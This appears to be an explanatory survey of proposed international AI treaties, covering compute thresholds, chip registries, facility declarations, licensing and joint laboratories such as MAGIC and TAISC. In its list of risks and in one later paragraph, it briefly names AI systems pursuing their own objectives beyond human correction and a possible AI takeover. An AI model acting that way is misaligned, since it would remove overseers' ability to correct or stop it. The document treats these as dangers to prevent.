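# How proposed AI treaties combine rules on chips, data centres, training runs and developers

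## Four things an AI treaty can regulate, and why drafts combine them

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have used the phrase "AI treaty" to mean a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty is in force, but there are drafts and plans, several of them modelled on nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states comply. A trained AI model is a computer file, which inspectors cannot weigh as they can uranium, so whoever drafts an AI treaty must first decide what its rules should apply to.

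Most proposals choose from four objects: the AI chip, the facility that houses chips, the training run and the developer.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Owners are typically required to register their chips and update the registry whenever a chip is sold or moved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with hardware because chips are physical goods, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. It adds that a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography that fabrication requires.

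Facilities are data centres, the largest of which hold tens of thousands of these chips or more. Operators must usually declare where the site is, what chips it contains and, in some proposals, what work the chips do. The operator is often a different company from the one that builds the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers frequently rent computing power because building a data centre costs so much up front, although some own their sites or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. When the operator and developer are separate companies, a rule on facilities gives an authority a second source of information about the developer.

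Rules on training runs, the computations that produce or change a model, typically require a licence before a run of a given size begins. Rules on developers typically require audits, in which outsiders examine a company's safety practices or test its models. They can also set security standards, require incident reports and impose liability for harm. Rules on a finished model, such as tests before release, normally bind the company that made it, so they belong with the rules on developers.

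### How chips, time and training fit together

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular way. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the first large training run, also count as training because they change the parameters.

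Treaty drafts concentrate on training because it is easier to monitor than the use of finished models, a point Shavit (2023) made in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* A large training run needs many specialised chips for weeks or months. Once a model is trained, anyone who holds its parameters can copy them undetectably and may be able to run the copy on consumer hardware. Enforcing rules at that point would mean surveillance of private computers, which Shavit rejected on ethical grounds.

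The size of a run ties the first three objects together. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the relation:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × time

The result is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic steps, while speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which executes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. Proposals now tend to state hardware in H100-equivalents, where one Nvidia H100 counts as about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

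Take 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At the same rate of use, the 100,000 chips in the example would pass 10²⁶ in 29 days. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days, and one thousand would need eight years. The number of chips therefore limits what their owner can train in a given time, whether or not anyone inspects the runs.

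Outsiders know least about what share of their peak speed the chips reach. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical use in large runs at 30–50% of peak speed. At those rates, the total in the example is between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An authority that wants a safe upper bound can assume full use, which gives 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

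An inspector can also estimate training computation from the size of the model and its training data, without using hardware figures. For the language models in common use, it is roughly six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data and the number of passes over that data. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on one pass over 28.5 trillion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the run above. An inspector who also has the hardware figures can check the two estimates against each other.

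There is less agreement about which computation to include in the total than about how to add it up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that every operation count equally, whatever its numerical precision. A recital of the EU AI Act supports using the cumulative total. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and 14% in the largest case they cited among general-purpose models. However, those percentages date from 2024, and they also reported that work after the first run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would, which weakens the case for excluding it. If a treaty sets a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which a duty or ban applies, its definitions have to specify what counts, or developers will decide for themselves.

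### Why one layer is rarely enough

If a treaty only required licences for large training runs, nobody outside the data centre could tell whether an unlicensed run was under way. Shavit noted that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. He compared this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how they are configured and how long they run.

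By contrast, chip registration alone shows who has computing capacity but not how they use it. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the same set of chips can carry out one large training run, many small ones, or inference for paying customers. A state that relies only on registration can only allow every use or deny the chips altogether. Shavit saw the second choice in the US export controls of October 2022, which kept high-performance chips from China partly out of concern about military use, and so kept them from harmless users too.

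Declarations by facility can miss distributed training, in which several sites train one model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, and that someone evading a treaty would have good reason to split training this way. They also thought secret data centres might be hard to find. They advised monitoring both facilities and chips but relying mainly on chips, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

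That leaves self-reporting by the company, which Heim and colleagues warned may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. A customer can also split one training run across several cloud providers or accounts, so that no single provider sees a total above the threshold.

Each layer supplies a figure that another needs, as the accounting method described by Scher and Thiergart shows. Inspectors first establish how many chips exist and where they are. Facilities then log what the chips did, and inspectors check the logs, for instance by re-running part of the declared work. Finally, inspectors calculate whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a prohibited run. In the example above, 100,000 chips over 100 days make 10 million chip-days. If inspectors can confirm the use of 9.5 million, the remaining 500,000 could have produced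 about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak, or 4.3 × 10²⁵ at full speed, so a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP is impossible on those chips. But this conclusion depends on a complete registry, and 50,000 unregistered chips would overturn it. The method also needs verification tools, most of which Scher and Thiergart estimate require years of further work.

Obligations on developers cover risks that a threshold on training computation would miss. Heim and Koessler call training computation an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models pose little danger while some small ones pose a good deal, and because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a given capability requires. They would use a threshold as a first filter, then test the model to determine which safeguards it needs. Testing requires access to the company, as do staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which Scher and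 Thiergart rate as likely to work for checking a wide range of claims.

Adding layers has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues list risks of governing AI through computing power, including threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets, and each added duty gives the authority more information. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that an international agreement may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security keep advanced AI inside the United States, where domestic law could govern it, at least for a time. The argument for combining layers is strongest where rival states both have the chips and neither trusts the other.

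### The risks that the proposals cite

Five dangers recur in the reasons that drafters give for their designs:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue objectives of their own, and people can no longer stop or correct them.
- Misuse by non-state actors: criminals or terrorists use a capable model to do harm, for example through automated cyberattacks.
- Racing between states: governments cut back on testing and safeguards because each fears that the other will get ahead.
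- Spread to states outside an agreement: chips, models or developers move to countries that have accepted no limits.
- Concentration of power: a few companies or governments gain decisive control over AI, possibly through the very body set up to govern it.

### Draft treaties, plans and calls

The proposals also differ in how finished they are. A draft treaty consists of articles that states could sign, with definitions and duties for each party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has this form. Under its article on training, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above certain thresholds, and not to permit them within its jurisdiction.

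A governance plan describes institutions and rules without giving their legal wording. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes domestic regulation, an international agency with inspectors, an agreement to withhold large quantities of advanced chips from states that have not been found compliant, and a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI.

A political call asks governments to act and leaves most of the design open. Persuasion's 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban, arguing that no known technique would keep people in control of such systems. Governments also issue calls. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and consideration of a UN body to verify compliance. Neither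 the United States nor China signed it, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

An omission is more conclusive in a draft treaty than in a call for one. If a draft places no duty on chip owners, they have none under it, whereas a call may leave out such a duty only because nobody has reached the question yet.

As of December 2026, no treaty with these layers is in force. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed such international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and diplomacy since then has dealt with other matters. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents, according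 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That account did not include limits on chips, facilities or training runs. Later that month, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 was signed by 88 countries, but Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) says the last twelve, including the United States, signed because a clause made it voluntary and non-binding.

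The following sections cover draft treaties and governance plans from 2023 to 2026 that are specific enough to show who must do what. They favour designs that combine duties on at least two of the four objects, but include for contrast some proposals that rely mainly on the chip supply or on developers alone. They leave out documents that only call for action, because these contain too few duties to compare. Many of the designs come from researchers and campaign groups, so the selection does not show what governments would accept.

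## The 2023 compute cap treaty and the exempt multinational laboratory

The earliest of these treaties were drafted in autumn 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who both worked at the campaign group Control AI, wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which would ban AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. The current version lists only Miotti as author. A month before this treaty, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) had proposed that one international laboratory should train above such a cap while everyone else stayed below it. No government has adopted either proposal.

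### What the treaty would ban

The main duties are in Article II, which sets two thresholds. Above the "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, each state would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems, civilian or military. Between this threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards. The article's examples include outside audits, information security and probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering that estimates the chance of an accident. Each state would write its own version of this obligation on developers.

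Both thresholds are low by present standards. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and a thousand would pass it in 29 days. A single chip would reach the Danger Threshold in 29 days. The ban on possession and use has no exception for existing models, so states would have to withdraw any that exceeded the cap.

Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they took. This covers the case where someone finds an algorithm efficient enough to produce a dangerous system below the cap. However, Article I defines human-level AI only as human-level performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". It provides no test, so two states could disagree about whether a particular system was lawful.

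The definitions also have a technical problem, because Article I counts only single-precision operations (arithmetic on 32-bit numbers). Developers mostly train large models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reading would leave most of that work out of the total. Counting every operation equally, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, would close this gap.

### How the cap is chosen and revised

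Miotti and Wasil wrote a companion policy paper for the Bletchley summit, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which also now lists only one author. It explains the figure of 10²⁴ as around the size of ChatGPT and observes that most AI development needs far less. It also cites GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years, and Hans Moravec's 1998 extrapolation that computers would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s.

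These are reasons to act early, but they do not justify choosing 10²⁴ FLOP over a figure ten times larger or smaller. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would begin regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

Under Articles III and X, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the text calls "imperfect proxies". The drafters expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. A yearly meeting may be too slow, because Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler argued for revisions as often as every couple of months. The draft also has no voting rule for changing a threshold.

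### Emergencies, whistleblowers and hardware reports

Article IV requires each state to develop an emergency plan and test it regularly. A state would have to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the cap. It would also have to be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off its API, the interface through which customers use a model on the developer's servers. In *Taking control*, Miotti suggested drills every few months, in which a government might have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Such a drill would test control over models that companies host themselves, but would do little about a stolen copy.

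Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers, who would have to report dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. States would also protect whistleblowers, defined as people who report either to the state where the work takes place or to a trusted international agency. If that state were running the prohibited project, only reporting to the agency would help, and the treaty does not create the agency.

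Under Article V, which covers chips and facilities, each state would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The reporting procedure would have to let inspectors verify that declared facilities were not training above the cap, and help them detect secret facilities. "Advanced hardware" means chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. Since one H100 can do that in a month, the definition excludes very few AI chips. Which hardware must be reported therefore depends almost entirely on the minimum size of a "large concentration", which the treaty does not specify.

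The treaty would cover chips and facilities only as a way to check compliance. Nobody would need permission to buy chips or build a data centre, and no registry would record chip sales. States would be responsible for reporting and would need their own laws to get the information from operators.

### What it borrows and what it postpones

Miotti named three models for the treaty: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a blueprint published earlier in 2023. The paper does not match clauses to models, but the models for several clauses are easy to recognise.

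The draft takes the purpose of its Geneva conferences almost word for word from the NPT, along with the promise to negotiate in good faith on ending an arms race and the right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardise a country's supreme interests. Unlike the NPT, it requires reviews every year instead of every five years, and six months' notice of withdrawal instead of three.

The compute cap treaty's ban looks more like the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the CWC forbids all its parties to develop, possess, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II of the compute cap treaty applies a similar list of prohibitions to every party. Article V requires states to declare hardware, much as the CWC requires them to declare relevant facilities.

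Both older treaties had an inspectorate, however, as the CWC created one and the NPT used the existing IAEA. Article VI of the compute cap treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith to establish an agency. Later talks would also have to settle the rules for independent investigators, the sharing of AI's benefits and the measures against an arms race. Until those talks succeeded, the cap would depend on self-reporting. The text contains no penalties, and states would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

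The treaty would be easy to bring into force, because only two states need to ratify it, compared with 65 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But two small countries could then be bound by a cap that no leading developer had to observe.

### The layers of TAISC

Scholefield and colleagues attribute TAISC to Tolga Bilge, who later wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti and two others. The treaty would set two limits on the compute used to develop a model. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research AI safety and the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

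*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter posted in November 2023, called for a similar package of thresholds that fall over time, a collaborative safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and a commission to monitor compliance. It also proposed giving countries access to safe models through APIs, so that they would have less reason to race to build their own. None of its core components places a duty on chips or facilities.

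Like TAISC, the compute cap treaty uses training computation to separate what is allowed from what is not, but it does not mention a laboratory that may exceed the cap. Its future agency would research "highly powerful" systems and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Article II makes no exception for the agency, so it is unclear whether the agency could train above 10²⁴ FLOP to obtain that evidence.

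### MAGIC: one laboratory above the cap

In the MAGIC paper, Hausenloy and colleagues argued that auditing a finished model comes too late, because an advanced system could improve rapidly during training. They wanted constant oversight of each run and the ability to stop it at signs of dangerous capabilities. They thought this required a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else.

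They suggested a lower threshold, above which national authorities would require reports and audits, and a higher one, above which training would be "prohibited by default". They proposed 10²⁴ FLOP for the moratorium. The treaty written a month later has the same two tiers under different names. In *Taking control*, Miotti combined the two plans. MAGIC would set the thresholds, and regulators it certified would supervise companies between the two.

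| Proposal | Only the joint laboratory may train | Nobody may train |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC | 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MAGIC | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed ceiling |
| Compute cap treaty | No exemption stated | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |

MAGIC relies more on rules for facilities and chips than the treaty does. Member states would require cloud providers to block any training run above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would require no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of runs for business reasons. That seems optimistic, because customers can split a run between providers and some developers own their data centres.

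For the longer term, the 2023 treaty proposal included a directory of chips, along with export controls on AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. The controls would apply to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules. These measures are the beginnings of rules on chips, but their purpose is still to enforce the moratorium. They would not limit how many chips a company in a compliant state could own.

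### Should anyone be exempt?

One reader of the draft treaty objected in an online comment that the exempt laboratory, MAGIC, would run the same risk as any other. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely, and an AI that escapes control is just as dangerous if an international body built it. The reader argued that if the cap is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, states will want to cross it for their own important projects, but if it is so high that nobody can be certain, MAGIC should not cross it either.

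Hausenloy and colleagues had argued that it matters who develops AI. Safer designs are likely to be less capable for the same money, so companies that adopt them lose to rivals that do not. A monopoly would remove that pressure. MAGIC would start with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to match existing capabilities with provably safe systems. Only then would it slowly build more capable ones, and if it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

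The laboratory would also keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and bind them to secrecy. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as having stayed secret from 1942 to 1946 with about 130,000 people working on it. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies obtained the project's bomb designs during the war.

The argument about racing answers part of the objection. A laboratory that is free to stop can reasonably be expected to have fewer accidents than one that fears being overtaken. But answering the rest requires a way to prove that a system is safe, and the authors conceded that they lacked substantial evidence for safer designs. In *Taking control*, Miotti went further and acknowledged that experts do not know how to show "affirmative safety", meaning positive evidence that a system is safe rather than a failure to find danger.

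If MAGIC followed its own rule strictly, then, it could not yet build anything more capable than existing models, and in that respect the exemption would differ little from a complete ban. The danger is that MAGIC would accept weaker evidence than the rule requires. *Taking control* leaves the judgement to MAGIC's researchers and world leaders, and it has MAGIC set the cap, enforce it against others and work above it. An independent body with the power to refuse a training run would make the exemption easier to defend, but neither paper proposes one.

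The reader also doubted that states would accept the arrangement, since "nobody may build this" is easier to argue for than "we will build it and you may not". The NPT is evidence against this doubt, because nearly every state has joined it even though it is openly unequal. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly hoped to attract members by sharing scientific and economic benefits with all signatories, but they did not address whether the moratorium was politically feasible. *Taking control* envisaged most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit, but they did not do so.

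Forethought's later paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. It does so partly because such a project could reduce racing and would have more time to manage misalignment than private companies would. It also warns that centralisation could lead to abuse of power, and that a bureaucratic project could cause an AI takeover through incompetence.

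### What later drafts kept

The idea of a joint laboratory has reappeared in several forms. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others in which an international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. As in TAISC, the laboratory would also have a limit. Above an "unacceptable" level of risk, it would stop development until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. This partly answers the reader's objection, although someone would still have to judge the risk before training began.

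A later treaty draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead allow exemptions for particular activities. Under Article IV, an international agency's council could authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology.

The two-tier threshold has lasted better than the exempt laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 agreement proposes monitoring training runs above 10²² FLOP and banning those above 10²⁴, the same cap that Miotti and Wasil chose. Later plans also reuse their supervised band, in which developers must satisfy a regulator before they proceed. Some of these plans add the agency and hardware controls that the 2023 treaty left to negotiation.

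## Certified national regulators and conditional access to chips

The compute cap treaty and MAGIC would stop most developers from training above a fixed size. Two other proposals would let large training runs continue under national regulators and use access to chips to persuade more states to regulate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body to certify those regulators. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposed four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025. No government has adopted either plan.

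### How certification would work

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave national authorities to oversee companies and their projects. They took the idea from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground aircraft itself, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Shipping has a similar system, as does the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

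States with advanced AI industries would first set up their own regulators and help other countries do the same. Through the IAIO, they would then agree minimum standards for developers, data centres and regulators. To be certified, a state would have to write the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues expected the assessment to cover results as well as statutes, like the FATF's, which judges countries on 11 outcomes. A state without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the IAIO to do so, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

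As an example of such standards, they sketched three licences:

- Models: a developer would need a licence to build and deploy a model above, for instance, 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to describe the data, training procedure and hardware in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the run took place on that hardware.
- Developers: a company training above a certain amount of computation would need its own licence, which would depend on its security, its past compliance and how it shares its models.
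- Data centres: operators with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects. They would also account for the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones.

The compute cap treaty uses the same threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it bans larger training runs instead of requiring a licence for them. Much of the enforcement here would come from the rule on data centres, because a developer without a licence would find no large operator willing to serve it. The two example thresholds leave a gap, since a site with just under 1,000 H100-equivalents would need no licence, yet could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Trager and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and suggested that regulators might measure a site's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and watch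 for groups of smaller sites that could train a model together.

Chips play a smaller part in the scheme. The IAIO could track who owns AI hardware and where it is, but the paper presents this as optional and recommends only that governments explore a registry.

### Trade measures against uncertified states

Certification would matter because participating states would restrict trade with uncertified ones. They would refuse to import AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified, and they would not export specialised chips or other inputs to uncertified states. The paper suggests copying the rule against undercutting used by existing export control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from simply going to another.

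*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a violator normally also hurts the states that do it, so each has a reason to leave the job to others. Under the strong version, the penalty applies automatically, and states would have to act together to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that this version would be harder to launch. If a major market left, others might follow until the scheme fell back to its basic form or collapsed.

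They cited a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Their evidence from individual regimes is weaker. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, but aircraft also improved a great deal over that period. The share of countries complying with FATF recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that countries changed their rules, but the authors noted that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

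The import ban would also be harder to apply than its aviation equivalent. Aircraft are registered and land at airports, while software can cross a border unnoticed, and Trager and colleagues conceded that export control methods would have to evolve to deal with it. The ban's effect would depend largely on how broadly states defined an AI product. If it covered all goods designed or made with the help of uncertified AI, it could cover a large part of ordinary trade, and importing states would hurt themselves by enforcing it. A ban on AI services alone would be more practical but would put less pressure on outsiders.

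International trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. The authors argued that its exceptions for safety and national security would permit both kinds of restriction, as long as states did not use them as disguised protectionism.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The main reason to certify states instead of inspecting companies is to protect developers' secrets. International inspectors with access to the leading developers could learn training methods that rival governments want, and hackers could steal the inspectors' records. Under the IAIO, national regulators would see this information and pass on only what was necessary.

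Some standards are difficult to set without sharing sensitive technical information. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, its national regulator could lower the licensing threshold, but explaining the change to the IAIO might reveal the discovery to competitors. Trager and colleagues suggested that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, but admitted that this would be less persuasive. They also pointed to the IAEA, which limits the number of staff who can see national intelligence and punishes leaks.

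This arrangement makes the IAIO depend on the state it is assessing. Governments don't benefit from crashes by their own airlines, but a government racing a rival to develop AI might benefit from ignoring an unlicensed training run. Certification is therefore better suited to risks that all governments want to reduce, such as criminal misuse, than to a race between the leading powers.

It would also leave out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI because private companies were ahead and arms control is slow. But a government could exempt a project from the rules by putting it under military authority.

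The scheme is at least easy to start, because a few states could set up the IAIO among themselves, and Harack noted that it would not need a treaty. The authors hoped that a global summit would lead to agreement on the IAIO's structure within six months, but this did not happen after the Bletchley summit.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield also starts from national regulation, but adds an international agency that could eventually inspect data centres itself. He describes the difference between monitoring states and monitoring projects as a matter of degree. The larger change is an agreement on chips that would back up the agency, much as the NPT backs up the IAEA.

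| Institution | What it would cover | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators | Training runs, data centres, developers and model releases | Misuse or accidents involving unsafe or stolen models |
| International AI Agency | National standards, developers' compliance and the largest data centres | States weakening their rules to get ahead |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Sales and location of advanced chips | Spread to states with inadequate rules |
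| US-led allied partnership | The largest training runs | Racing, and control by one company or state |

National rules would tighten gradually. Companies would first notify the government of training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before starting a run. Regulators could also require better security and block the release of a model that failed its tests. To detect undeclared runs, an auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be running a workload its owner had not reported. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, so companies as well as states would have a reason to accept it.

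The plan built partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked six months before the paper appeared.

The International AI Agency (IAIA) would set common standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they did, later try remote monitoring, and finally inspect the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield expected this to take a long time, since the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

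The fourth institution would build models itself. The United States, its allies and their leading companies would share the cost of very large clusters, an arrangement that Belfield compared to the F-35 fighter programme. Unlike MAGIC, the partnership would not begin with a ban on everyone else. But if it went well, other projects might be merged into it, and chip makers might sell to it first or even exclusively for a time.

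In Belfield's own judgement, this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. He thought allies would restrain the project because they could withdraw, but he also expected the US government to make the final decisions. An exclusive supply of chips would greatly strengthen that government's position, so the partnership could add to the concentration of power it is meant to limit.

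The plan assumes that more capable models will keep requiring more computation. Belfield considered a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, about 29 million of them would complete the run in 100 days. He accepted that the case for all four institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for computing sites on that scale.

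### The stages of the Secure Chips Agreement

Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. The Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same principle to large quantities of advanced AI chips. It would still allow factories to make these chips, whereas some later proposals would ban the production of chips capable of frontier training.

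In the first phase, each chip would get a unique ID, and makers and sellers would report every transfer to a registry until the chip was destroyed. Belfield thought reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start with. Governments would also share aggregate data on large data centres and large cloud computing jobs in their territory, which would help cover customers who rent computing power.

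The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would have to answer for it, which would give sellers a reason to check their customers. Auditors would visit companies at random to compare the record with the hardware. They would only need to check a sample, because anyone diverting chips for a frontier training run would need so many. If a reseller had secretly passed on 2% of a large stock, auditors who checked 200 chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing.

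In the third phase, manufacturers would build controls into the chips:

- Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, would make it harder to steal models.
- Location checks would measure how long a chip took to answer a signal.
- Networking limits would slow the connections between chips, so that nobody could combine them into a large training cluster.
- Remote enforcement would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving authorisation.
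- Multiparty control would prevent a training run from starting until several parties had approved it.

A chip diverted from Europe to China would respond tens of milliseconds late. Belfield's estimate of a few microseconds is much too low, because light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond. Diversion over that distance would therefore be easier to detect than he suggested. These controls come third because most of them still needed research when he wrote.

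In the fourth phase, members would stop supplying advanced chips to any state that did not take part in the IAIA or meet its standards. The agreement would also prohibit members from using their chips for "excessively risky" training runs, but Belfield gave no FLOP limit or other test of excessive risk. National regulators would presumably decide which runs were too risky by applying IAIA standards. If a member broke the rules, the others could cut off new chips at once, but its existing chips would keep working unless they could be disabled remotely. Belfield relied on chips going out of date quickly, so a state without new supplies would fall behind.

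### Is access to chips enough of an incentive?

The incentive should work best on countries that import all their advanced chips. Belfield named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that lacked an effective regime for frontier AI and might resent the restrictions. They would have few alternatives, because the supply chain depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

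The two plans differ on whether certification guarantees access to chips. Under Belfield's agreement, states that complied could buy large quantities of chips. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient, because exporters already apply other criteria. A state could therefore reform its laws and still be refused chips on political grounds, though its AI products could enter certified markets.

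China is the hardest case. US export controls already restrict its access to advanced chips, so the United States has carried out much of the threat to withhold them and is left with the offer to relax the controls. Belfield argued that his agreement would be less hostile than the existing policy because it would give China a way to regain access. But he thought the IAIA would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of antagonism between the two countries, Chinese objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. If China cannot join the agency that judges compliance, it has no obvious way to qualify for the chips.

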